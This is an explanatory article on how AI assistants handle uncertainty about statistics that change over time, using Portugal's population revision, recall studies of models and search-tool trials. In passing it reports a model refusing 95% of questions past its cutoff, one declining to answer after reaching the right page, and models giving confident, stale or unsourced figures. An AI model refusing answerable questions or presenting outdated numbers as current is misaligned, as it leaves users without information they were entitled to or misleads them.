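# How AI assistants should express uncertainty about numbers that change over time

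## Why a number tied to a date is uncertain

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for numbers that are correct only as of a date, including a country's population, the price of a commodity, an interest rate or the number of people out of work. An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a huge body of text, and that text ends at some date. Unless the assistant searches the web, it answers from what the model learned in training, and the number has usually changed since then. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example of the European Central Bank's interest rate. The question calls for today's rate, but the model has only the rate from the end of its training, so it often gives a "confident yet incorrect" response.

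An assistant can express uncertainty about a number that changes over time by rounding it, attaching a date to it, or giving a range with a probability. The best choice depends on where the error comes from and how large it is likely to be.

### One question, three dates

Suppose someone asks an assistant in early December 2026 how many people live in Portugal. The assistant has no search tool, and its training data end in February 2026. The most recent official count those data could contain is from June 2025, when INE, the national statistics office, reported a resident population of 10,749,635 as of 31 December 2024. The newspaper Barlavento covered that release in *População em Portugal voltou a aumentar mas envelhecimento acentuou-se*, which includes the figure.

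Three dates matter here. The *reference date* is the date the figure describes, here 31 December 2024. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, here February 2026. The third is the date of the question. The figure's *age* is the time from the reference date to the date of the question, here about 23 months. Counting from the knowledge cutoff instead would give ten months, less than half the actual age.

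A model's knowledge may end less sharply than a single cutoff month suggests. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cutoff dates developers disclose vary in scope and definition. Its dataset has 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. Its curve for a model's accuracy has a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau, which is consistent with knowledge that thins out over several months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also says that a model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated cutoff.

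Some models receive two of the three dates in plain text. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines chat templates, the fixed text that software places around a conversation before the model reads it. The template for Meta's Llama models prints a cutoff of December 2023 directly above today's date, and the templates for four other model families also pair the two dates. No template can supply the reference date, because it varies among the figures a model has learned.

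### Four sources of error

Suppose the assistant says that Portugal's population is 10.6 million. In June 2026 the national statistics office, INE, published a new count in *Em 2025, população residente em Portugal atinge 11,4 milhões*, which puts the population at 11,424,031 on 31 December 2025. The assistant's answer is 824,031 lower, and the model did not cause most of that gap.

*Recall error* is the difference between the number a model gives from memory and the published number. The office had published 10,749,635, so the invented answer of 10.6 million has a recall error of 149,635.

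*Revision* accounts for far more. Statistical offices publish a figure and later replace it, and each published version is called a *vintage*. The June 2026 release reports growth of 36,809 people during 2025, which implies 11,387,222 residents at the end of 2024. A year earlier, the same office's figure for that day was 637,587 lower. Between the two releases, the office switched to a method based entirely on administrative records (tax, social security, school enrolment and others) and added data on immigrants' regularisation cases that the migration agency had been processing. It kept its definition of a resident. In an interview for *Tínhamos mais habitantes do que aqueles que nós imaginávamos* (Gorjão Henriques, 2026), the sociologist Pedro Góis called the change of method radical. The headline quotes his remark that "we had more inhabitants than we imagined".

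A revision like this changes every ratio that uses population. ECO News' *Portugal slips in EU wealth-per-head ranking* (2026) recalculated Portugal's 2025 output per head as 76.6% of the EU average instead of 81%, which moved the country from 18th to 22nd place even though it had not suddenly become poorer.

Some statistics are revised much more than others. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares the first-released and latest year-over-year growth rates for several US statistics. The standard deviation of the revisions (a measure of their typical size) was 0.10 percentage points for consumer prices, 0.40 for payroll employment, and 4.51 for gross domestic product. Occasional overhauls of the national accounts inflate the GDP figure, and one of them moved a growth rate by 15.1 points. Still, a US inflation rate that an assistant remembers for a past month will probably remain accurate,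 while a GDP growth rate it remembers may well be out of date.

*Drift* is the change in the true value since the figure's date. People usually mean this error when they call a model out of date, but here it is the smallest of the three, at 36,809 people during 2025, or 0.32%. That amount would have been a poor guide to other years, since the revised series shows growth of 330,587 in 2022, nine times as much. Calculating drift in advance requires a record of how fast the quantity has changed in the past.

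The last source of uncertainty is *measurement and definition*. Even the newest figure is an estimate, and it may count something other than what the user had in mind. Santiago's metropolitan area has 7.6 million residents, but the municipality of Santiago at its centre has far fewer. A wage that rises 5% while prices rise 3% has gone up 5% in nominal terms and about 2% in real terms. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) points out that even the definition of "unemployed" depends on conventions that change.

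Different definitions alone can produce several correct answers. In December 2025, FRED's *Population, Total for Portugal* showed the World Bank's figure for 2024 as 10,694,681. This midyear estimate equals the average of the national office's old counts for the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. After the revision, *Resident population*, from the Portuguese statistics database Pordata, gives 11,295,785 for 2024, which is the average of the new counts for the same two dates. Someone who wants "the population of Portugal in 2024" can therefore find four credible numbers, from 10.69 to 11.39 million.

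Chile shows how large the measurement problem can be. The Rio Times' *Chile Hits 20 Million People, Then Faces A Long Population Decline* reports that the country's 2024 census counted 18,480,432 people and that its statistics office projected 20,150,948 residents for June 2026. The World Bank's number for 2024, in FRED's *Population, Total for Chile*, is 19,764,771, almost 1.3 million higher than that year's census count. At the World Bank series' pace of growth from 2024 to 2025, Chile would need more than thirteen years to add that many people.

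The four errors add up exactly. Write *x* for the model's answer, *P*(*r*) for the figure it learned for reference date *r*, *P′*(*r*) for the latest vintage of that same figure, *P′*(*q*) for the latest vintage at a later date *q*, and *T*(*q*) for the true value of what the user meant. Then

*T*(*q*) − *x* = [*P*(*r*) − *x*] + [*P′*(*r*) − *P*(*r*)] + [*P′*(*q*) − *P′*(*r*)] + [*T*(*q*) − *P′*(*q*)]

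and the brackets are, in order, recall error, revision, drift as the latest vintage measures it, and measurement and definition. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) does the same bookkeeping for economic forecasts, splitting the total miss into the error against the first official estimate and the revision that follows. For the Portuguese example:

| Source of error | From | To | Gap |
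|---|---|---|---|
| Recall error | 10,600,000 (the answer) | 10,749,635 (end of 2024, published June 2025) | 149,635 |
| Revision | 10,749,635 | 11,387,222 (end of 2024, as of June 2026) | 637,587 |
| Drift during 2025 | 11,387,222 | 11,424,031 (end of 2025) | 36,809 |
| Measurement and definition | 11,424,031 | the true number | unknown |

All the known gaps here are in the same direction, but gaps can also offset each other. If a model recalls too high a figure for a growing country, the figure may happen to be close to the current one because the country has grown since.

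### What looking the number up would fix

A search would remove the recall error, provided the assistant copies the right number from the right page, and would replace the old vintage with the newest one. It would also reduce the drift, but only to the change since the latest reference date, which for Portugal in December 2026 is already eleven months old. It would partly resolve the uncertainty about definition, since a good statistical page includes a definition of what is counted, and the assistant can pass that on or ask the user which meaning applies.

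Searching can't remove the rest of the uncertainty, because it can't find a revision that the statistical office has yet to make or correct an error in the count itself. Even figures that appear to update live are partly estimates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) describes the agency's World Population Clock, which displays a running total of the world's population. Some of the underlying data may be several years old, so the clock uses projections from earlier estimates, and those may change as new data come in.

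### Intervals, and how to judge them

If some error is unavoidable, the assistant can give an *interval*, a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, called the *nominal level*. For example, it might give 90% intervals for the populations of ten countries. If nine of them contain the true population, the *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is 90%. Coverage equals the nominal level, so the assistant is *calibrated* on this small set.

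Ten questions are too few to tell whether an assistant's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. If the questions are independent, an assistant whose intervals contain the truth only 75% of the time will still get nine or ten out of ten right in about 24% of such tests. In a larger test, *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that none of eleven models reached 90% coverage.

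Coverage also doesn't measure how informative an interval is. An interval from zero to eight billion people contains the population of any country, but it is too wide to be useful. Requiring exactly 90% coverage doesn't help much, because an assistant could achieve it by giving nine intervals that wide and a tenth that is very narrow and wrong.

So intervals should also be judged by their *sharpness*, which is how narrow they are, regardless of the true values. If a second assistant's ranges also contain the true population nine times out of ten but are half as wide, its answers are more useful. Forecasters combine the two properties with a rule that *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) quotes as "maximize sharpness subject to calibration". Calibration comes first because, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) puts it, a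 forecast that is sharp but uncalibrated is not trustworthy.

The *interval score* combines an interval's width and the size of any miss into one number, with lower being better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus, if the truth falls outside, twenty times the distance from the truth to the nearest end. The factor of twenty is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss. If the latest count for Portugal, 11.42 million, is the truth, then an interval from 10.5 to 11.0 million has a width of 0.5 and misses by 0.42, so it scores 0.5 + 20 × 0.42 = 8.9, measured in millions. An interval from 10 to 12 million contains the truth and scores 2. An interval from zero to eight billion also contains it but scores 8,000.

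### A past value and a present one

An assistant can use the same remembered figure to answer how many people lived in Portugal at the end of 2024 and how many live there now, but the two questions call for different intervals.

The past value is fixed but poorly known. Van der Bles and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. It usually concerns something past or present that we don't know but could in principle. Their example is a coin that someone has flipped and immediately covered. The coin already shows heads or tails, but we don't know which. An interval for a value at the end of 2024 has to allow for recall error, revision and mismeasurement, but it need not widen simply because another month has passed.

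Today's population is also a fact, and a perfect census this morning could establish it. But a model whose data stop in February has to forecast it, even though the user asked in the present tense. The model's interval has to cover all the uncertainty in the past value plus the drift over the 23 months since then, and it should be wider still if the user asks next spring.

An assistant asked for Portugal's population today could give the 10.7 million it remembers, with or without the date. Adding "at the end of 2024" makes the date clear but doesn't account for the revision. Extrapolating from the old vintage allows for drift but also leaves out the revision. That vintage showed growth of 109,909 people during 2024, and 23 months at that pace leads to about 10.96 million, so the assistant might give a range of 10.8 to 11.1 million. The whole range would be more than 300,000 below the official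 count for the end of 2025. A range wide enough to allow for both drift and revision might run from 10.5 to 11.5 million, which is precise enough to settle an argument over dinner but too vague for working out output per head. Qin and Andriushchenko report that GPT-5.1 and similar models gave a range unprompted when asked for Montreal's population in 2027. A model asked about "today" is also forecasting, though the word hides this.

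## How accurately models reproduce published statistics, from memory and by search

The Portuguese example used a made-up answer to illustrate recall error. In *Total Recall?* (2025), Crane, Karra and Soto measured real recall errors by asking the original Claude Sonnet 3.5 for four American statistics, quarter by quarter back to the 1940s, and comparing its answers with the official record. The model dates from June 2024 and is now far behind the best ones. Its training data ended in April 2024 and it had no search tool, so it answered from memory.

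### What Claude Sonnet 3.5 remembered

The four statistics were the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the past four quarters, and the annualized quarterly growth rates of real GDP and industrial production. Crane and colleagues instructed the model to reason step by step before giving the fully revised value. They sent each query ten times, used a second model to extract the number from each reply, and averaged the ten numbers.

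They report the root mean squared error, a typical size of miss that gives large misses extra weight. In percentage points, it came to:

| Statistic | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.46 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Real GDP growth | 3.68 | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production growth | 13.45 | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

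These errors imply intervals of very different widths. If misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, a 90% interval extends about 1.64 times the typical miss either side of the answer. For a quarter in the 2010s, that means roughly ±0.1 points for unemployment, ±0.25 for inflation, ±1.8 for GDP growth and ±4.3 for industrial production. An assistant that remembers GDP growth of 2% for some quarter would have to say "between 0 and 4%", a range that includes both stagnation and a boom.

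The contrast between the series comes partly from how statisticians construct them. Expressing a quarter's growth as an annual rate multiplies both the growth and any error by about four, so a miss of 1.07 points is about 0.27 points of actual growth in that quarter. Unemployment also moves slowly, so a model that had learned only a rough figure for each year would still come close in most quarters, whereas GDP growth can jump by several points and back again. Sonnet 3.5 followed recessions and recoveries in GDP but missed many of the quarterly swings, and it reproduced almost none of the swings in industrial production.

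Recall was worse for older decades, possibly because less text from before the internet is online. Crane and colleagues warn against relying on this explanation, because the economy was also more volatile then, and a model that smooths over the swings will make larger errors when the swings are larger.

Errors also grew in the year before the training cutoff, roughly doubling for most of the four series, although this rests on few quarters. The authors suggest that the training data contain less about those months, since books and academic papers on an economic period appear long after the press releases. This fits the gradual decline in accuracy that Li, Wan and colleagues found around the cutoff. The larger errors affect the figures that users probably ask about most. An interval based on how well a model recalls the 2010s may well be too narrow for the last year it knows about.

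When the prompts asked about quarters after the cutoff, the model kept giving numbers, through 2027. These numbers followed a smooth trend and missed both the weak GDP reading and the strong industrial production reading of early 2025.

Some of the model's errors tended to go in one direction. Its inflation figures were too high by an average of about one percentage point in the 1970s and 0.6 points in the 1980s. Its figures for industrial production growth were too low before 2000 and somewhat too high afterwards. An interval centred on a biased answer is in the wrong place, and widening it equally on both sides is an inefficient way to correct it.

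### Mixed vintages and mixed quarters

Another cause of the GDP errors is that a statistical agency's first release of a figure, the *first print*, gets most of the press coverage, while later revisions get little. Crane and colleagues therefore also asked the model for the first print of GDP growth. For the 2010s, its typical error fell to 0.55 points, about half its error on revised figures. For the 1980s and 1990s, though, the model did slightly worse on first prints than on revised figures.

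To test whether the model keeps the two vintages apart, they looked for the weighted average of the published figures that best predicts its answers for 1980 to 2019:

answer ≈ *w* × first print + (1 − *w*) × revised figure

If the model distinguished the two figures, *w* would be 0 when the prompt asks for the revised figure and 1 when it asks for the first print. The estimates were 0.41 and 0.66, respectively. So if an agency first reported growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%, the formula predicts that the model will answer about 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when asked for the first print, neither of which the agency published. Individual answers differed from the predictions by about 1.4 points, so the formula describes a tendency and can't predict a single answer.

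This complicates the sum of errors in the previous section, which assumes the model learned one published figure. For a heavily revised series, the model may have learned several vintages of the same figure, from text that often leaves the vintage unclear. Its answer then already includes part of the revision, so recall error and revision are hard to separate.

The second kind of smoothing mixes neighbouring quarters. A model with a blurred memory of GDP might return something like a moving average, in which strong growth next quarter pulls up its figure for this one. To detect this, the authors changed the prompt again. It asked for the first print and told the model not to use any data for later periods. They then calculated two quantities:

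*ε*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*)

*ω*(*t*+1) = *y*(*t*+1) − *f*(*t*+1)

Here *y* is the first published estimate of GDP growth, *ŷ* is the model's answer and *f* is the growth that professional forecasters in a long-running survey expected for the next quarter. The first quantity is the model's error and the second is the surprise in the following quarter. Nobody in quarter *t* could have known the next quarter's surprise, so if the model's answer used no later data, its errors should be unrelated to that surprise.

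A simple comparison showed no relationship between the answers and the next quarter's surprise. One appeared when the authors controlled for the forecast and for growth in the current quarter and the two before it. From 1990 to 2024, excluding the pandemic year 2020, a surprise of one percentage point in the next quarter went with an answer 0.16 points higher. From 1960 to 1989, the difference was 0.27 points. The relationship disappeared when they combined all the years, including 2020. The authors call the evidence preliminary, which seems right, because it depends on the controls and on forecasters having used the available information well. The evidence for mixed vintages is much stronger.

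Sonnet 3.5 also misidentified which figures had been published by a given date. For each day over 60 weeks starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues told the model to act as an analyst at 5 p.m. that day and to name the period covered by the latest release of a monthly indicator. They repeated this ten times for each of thirteen indicators. On 20.2% of the days, most of the answers for at least one indicator cited data that the agency had not yet published. The rate for any single indicator was lower (under 7% of days for consumer prices, and less for the rest), but the errors fell on different days for different indicators. A person might have made many of the same mistakes. For example, the jobs report for December 2014 came out on 9 January 2015, later than usual, and the model treated it as available a week early.

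The opposite mistake, citing an old release when a newer one was out, was even more common. When the model was told to name the newer release if it was at least 51% sure, its answers about construction spending improved and its answers about consumer prices got worse. The instruction mostly led the model to cite releases that weren't out yet instead of outdated ones.

### Ranges, and asking the same question ten times

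All of these results are based on single numbers that the model was instructed to give. In early trials, Sonnet 3.5 often replied with a range or declined to answer, so Crane and colleagues added "Please give me a numeric point estimate, not a range" to the prompt. This made the answers easy to score but removed the model's own expression of uncertainty, so the study can't show whether the model's ranges would have contained the published values.

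For inflation in the earlier decades, the model's ten repeated answers agreed closely with one another even in periods when they were too high by half a percentage point or more. Using their spread as an uncertainty interval would therefore have failed badly there, although widely scattered answers presumably do mean that the model is unsure.

The repeated answers for GDP growth varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.79 points. That is still smaller than the model's typical error, which was 1.07 points in its best decade, the 2010s, and 3.54 points in the 1970s. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses each word) to zero only reduced the standard deviation to 0.76 points.

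The spread of the model's answers gives some indication of how accurate they are. It was wider for GDP and industrial production, which the model recalled badly, than for the two series it recalled well. But the spread leaves out any error the answers share, so an interval based on it alone will tend to be too narrow.

The table above shows errors for the average of ten answers, but a user normally asks once. If the spread of answers for the 2010s was about average, a single answer on GDP growth typically missed by closer to 1.3 points than 1.07.

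### Why another study found exact recall

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reported better results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The model reproduced the closing level of the S&P 500 share index exactly on some dates, the unemployment rate to a tenth of a percentage point, and precise figures for quarterly GDP growth. It also recalled the prices of individual shares, more accurately for well-known companies and recent years. It showed no recall for dates after the cutoff.

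GPT-4o was also told to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%, a threshold that splits past quarters about evenly. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between 2010 and its real training cutoff, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after the real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

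The two studies' results differ partly because their aims did. Lopez-Lira and colleagues set out to show that a model has memorised economic data, and a set of exact answers is enough to show that. Crane and colleagues measured the typical error over every quarter, including those the model recalled poorly. Averaging ten answers can also hide exact ones. If six of the ten are exactly right and the other four are a point too high, the average is off by 0.4.

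That can't be the whole explanation. Many quarters have growth within a point of 2.5%, so a model whose answers typically miss by a point would often land on the wrong side of the threshold, and GPT-4o almost never did. Crane and colleagues, who knew of the other study's results, suggest that the results differ because of the model or the prompt. They didn't try their own prompts on GPT-4o because they had no easy access to OpenAI's models. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that a model that fails to recall a number under one prompt may recall it under another, so failing a test of memory doesn't show that the model never learned the number.

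Together, the two studies mean that a recall error measured on one model with one prompt doesn't carry over to another model or prompt. Both also show why tests on past data can mislead. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale. When they prompted the model to forecast as if from a past date, its forecasts matched those of established methods. A model can do well on a past date simply because it has read the outcome.

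### Statistics that people rarely quote

American unemployment and inflation are an easy test because they are among the most reported numbers in the world. Newer models still do poorly on figures that appear in fewer places. In *NaijaFacts* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5 answered 6,689 questions in English about the 54 countries of Africa. It got 97.7% of the questions on politics right and 95.8% of those on culture, but only 26.0% of the 5,358 questions on statistics such as fertility, mortality and economic indicators. Overall accuracy by country ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco.

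Models seem to have recalled older statistics little better than recent ones. Accuracy was 9.2% on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, no better than on questions about figures from 2024, even though the census results had been available for far longer. *NaijaFacts* attributes this to the form in which the numbers are published. Capitals and presidents appear in ordinary sentences all over the web, while a fertility rate may appear only in a table in a survey report.

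Marking answers right or wrong doesn't show how far off the wrong ones were. An assistant that gives a fertility rate of 5.1 when the published rate is 5.3 is marked wrong, even though it has told the user most of what they wanted to know. The size of the errors matters more than their number when setting the width of a range, and the American results can't show how large the errors would be for Chad.

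### Looking the number up

Several tests show how often assistants that search still land on the wrong page or copy the wrong number.

In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could reproduce the growth rates that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes in its *World Economic Outlook*. They asked for a table of growth rates from 2018 to 2025 for the G7, a group of seven large economies, using data from the latest issue. According to Conversable Economist's blog post on the paper, *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), accuracy was 34% when the team entered the prompt ten times in one conversation, 17% when they entered it once in each of ten separate conversations, and 14% when they entered it five times in a conversation where they had also loaded the latest issue.

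These percentages presumably count individual numbers, of which each table has 56 (seven countries and eight years), because shares of five whole tables would all be multiples of 20%. Even the 34% may overstate ChatGPT's accuracy. Within one conversation, a model's earlier answers are part of the input for its later ones, so the ten tables aren't independent, and one good table early on could have raised the whole score.

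The model did worst when it was given the document. That condition had only five runs, so the gap between 14% and 17% means little, but providing the source clearly didn't solve the problem. Kroese (2025), the IMF's chief statistician, described what appears to be the same test in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* in December 2025, which would make the ChatGPT version at least a year old by now. He wrote that most of the numbers were close but incorrect, and called this "arguably more dangerous than being wildly wrong", because plausible errors are harder to notice. If most of the errors were small, a modest range around each number might have contained the published one. But a user who asks for a table from a named source has no reason to want ranges, since the exact figures are there to copy.

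In an IMF presentation, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) showed an AI tool returning a debt figure of 117.1. That matches neither the October 2024 issue's figure for gross debt (123.256) nor its figure for net debt (97.594), which subtracts some of a government's financial assets.

A British trial tells more about causes. The UK Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), by Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, describes how a range of AI tools responded on 4 and 5 June 2025 to one question: by what percentage did UK GDP change in each quarter of 1973? Some of the answers were:

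| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 without search | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

ChatGPT accurately copied outdated figures from an old Office for National Statistics page. The Office had revised the figures for the first two quarters by 0.1 points at some time after 2018, but left the old page online at an almost identical address. Copilot answered correctly on a second attempt with the same prompt. Claude found the right page first, but it picked up the annual figures instead of the quarterly ones and declined to answer.

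Nellis told Research Live (*Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*) that the errors came mainly from old web pages with outdated figures. The evidence clearly supports this for ChatGPT. Nellis and Furness suspect the same of Copilot's first attempt, but its numbers differ from ChatGPT's in every quarter, so it would have to have used a different page. A revision of 0.1 points can't explain Perplexity's answer, which changed every time they repeated the question, or the summary at the top of Google's search results, which gave first-quarter growth as 9.6% even though the correct page was the first result below it. In those cases the tool seems to have misread a page, used a different measure of GDP or answered from memory.

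Working from memory alone, Meta's Llama gave 0.6, −0.9, 3.6 and 2.8% for the last quarter in four runs. Readers could at least see from the spread that these figures were unreliable, whereas Sonnet 3.5's inflation figures agreed closely and so gave no such sign.

The trial used one question and tools that have since changed. Nellis said that by September 2025 Google's chatbot and search summary were giving the same answers. Newer tests suggest that search now works well for a headline figure on a well-known official page. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (August 2026) tested an agent with web search on US economic indicators before and after their release. Within hours of each release, the agent had switched to the official figure, 4.30% for March unemployment and 2.0% for first-quarter GDP growth.

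Agents do worse when several versions of a number exist. The tasks in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) draw on decades of US Treasury Bulletins, in which later issues often revise earlier figures. For example, the December issue changed the September 2013 bulletin's figures for liabilities to foreigners in March, May and June. Agents frequently stopped at the first plausible number, even when explicitly told to find the most recently published one. When forced to check for revisions, they searched repeatedly until the accumulated text crowded out what they had already confirmed, and they fell back on approximations when they ran out of steps.

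*From Crawled to Published* (2025) includes an audit of failed searches in which an agent scored zero on 38 of 50 questions about financial filings. In all 38 cases, the agent found the right company but reported the wrong figure. One company's loss per share was $0.12 in the filing but $30.92 elsewhere on the web, because the company had since merged many old shares into fewer new ones, which multiplied the loss on each. Both figures can be correct, so an assistant should say whether its figure is based on the old or new shares. A range from $0.12 to $30.92 would not be useful.

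*TreasuryQA Bench* (October 2026) shows that agents can find the right page and still give the wrong number. Its 70 tasks are based on scanned US Treasury records. One asks how much spending on the Census Bureau's salaries and expenses account changed from 1979 to 1980. The printed subtotal for 1979 is $50,521,194.74, but the rows above it add up to about $10,000 more, so the correct answer is 9.11%, and an agent that uses the printed subtotal gets 9.13%. Across ten agents, 63.3% of attempts at percentage changes succeeded, as did 44.1% of attempts at shares of a total, where the usual mistake was dividing by the wrong total. The tasks are hard by design, so these rates are a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions.

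Users often can't tell which of these errors has occurred. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) says that AI systems have no built-in way of knowing that a source has been superseded. It cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. A search service may also answer from its own stored copy of a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), researchers tried to detect this by asking about the same page twice, 20 minutes apart, and checking whether the second answer was out of date. This worked only for Anthropic's service, which reports when it fetched each page. With the others, they couldn't reliably distinguish an old answer from a wrong one. xAI's service cited the page in nearly every answer, and in 46% of them it also said that it couldn't read the page.

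### Turning the question into a database query

The IMF's own remedy, also called StatGPT, gets the number from a statistical agency's database instead of from the language model. Many agencies make their data available in a standard format called SDMX, in which each figure has codes for attributes such as country, indicator and period. When a user asks a question in ordinary language, the model translates it into a query made of those codes. The agency's database runs the query and returns the published figure, which the model puts into a reply. This avoids both recall errors and the old web pages that misled ChatGPT. According to Tebrake and colleagues, users get the exact published figure every time. When Nellis and Furness wrote in 2025, they had seen only demonstrations, and StatGPT was not connected to the UK services that supply British data in SDMX.

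The model could still miscopy the number while writing the reply. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), from researchers at the World Bank, adds a check for such errors. After the model retrieves a value from the bank's database, software compares each number in the answer with what the database returned. In one example, the reply gives the Philippines' growth in 2024 as "projected to be 5.69%". Matching the digits would confirm the 5.69 but not the word "projected", which describes the figure's vintage.

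A query also has to specify the right indicator. One of Tebrake's slides shows twenty possible providers for a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries". Another lists eleven measures the user might mean, including two consumer price indexes and several price indexes for GDP. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the IMF paper, warns that when data has little description attached, a system may treat "inflation" as whichever indicator is easiest to reach, or return the wrong units or period. The reply then reproduces a published figure exactly but answers a different question. Giving an interval does little to address this error, but the assistant can name the series it used.

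Revisions can also change which answer is correct. A flawless query for Portugal's population at the end of 2024 would have returned very different numbers before and after the revision of June 2026. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tests agents on 30 requests for data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and scores the answers against copies of the data saved on 31 August 2026, because a later revision could otherwise have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

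In the days before each release, the agent that later switched to the official US figures had to forecast them, and both of its ranges were too narrow to include the result. It put March unemployment at 4.40 to 4.45%, but the official rate was 4.30%. It put first-quarter GDP growth at 2.1 to 2.3%, but the official figure was 2.0%. Because the same searches found the right values within hours of publication, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* concludes that retrieval was probably not the main problem.

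## Whether a model knows which date its number belongs to

An assistant that finds a figure on a web page can usually read its date there too. A model answering from memory has only the number and whatever it learned about when that number applied. To give a range of the right width, it needs both the figure's reference date and the date of the user's question.

In the Portuguese example, the figure for the end of 2024 is 23 months old when the user asks in early December 2026. If the model dates that figure to the end of 2025, it will allow for only 11 months of drift. If it dates the figure correctly but assumes it is still February 2026, when its training data end, it will allow for 13. If it makes both mistakes, it will allow for about one month, and its range will be far too narrow.

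### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a single knowledge cutoff for each model, but a model's knowledge of a subject can end well before that date. Researchers call the point where it ends the *effective cutoff* for that subject.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated the effective cutoffs of 35 models by asking them about the news. They started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and kept the 1,713 (about seven per week) whose answers were hard to predict before the event. One question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model must answer briefly or say that it doesn't know, and a second model scores the answer 0, 1 or 2.

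The researchers then sorted the scores by date and used an algorithm called PELT to find where the average suddenly drops. It divides the timeline into segments, each with its own average, and chooses the breaks that make these averages fit the scores best. Each extra break carries a penalty, so a few weeks of low scores don't count as a cutoff.

Some of the results were:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model states | Breaks found |
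|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

All of these models came out by August 2025, so the dates are of little use now, but the differences between the columns are informative. An assistant based on gpt-oss-120b would date its knowledge two years too early if it relied on its own statement, and ten months too late if it relied on the developer's date.

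One cutoff date may not be enough to describe what a model knows. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that, although most of the middle period is within its official cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models went through separate stages of training, with less data on the later period. That may be true of some, but eleven models from nine developers have their first break in scores in the same eight days of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training then. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have used the same web data. The second breaks vary more between models, and most are within six months of the developer's cutoff.

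Refusals also affect the estimates, because a model that declines to answer scores badly even if it has the information. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after its second break, while gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% after its break and answered most of the rest wrongly. A model can also rely on outdated numbers when the user hasn't asked for a number. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention, it relied on older, less protective US thresholds. It gave no sign that its information might be out of date, although 15 had become the EU's limit in February 2024.

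LLMLagBench combines all kinds of news, so it can't show how the effective cutoff differs by subject. One reason to expect differences is the makeup of the training data. According to Pęzik and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that recent web crawls contain a lot of old material and that developers fail to remove many duplicates. A subject with many old copies online will therefore tend to have an earlier effective cutoff than one that people write about afresh every week. Cheng and colleagues' method finds which month's version of a set of Wikipedia articles a model predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists their results, including that RedPajama-7B, an open model with training data up to June 2023, best predicts the Wikipedia text of June 2019.

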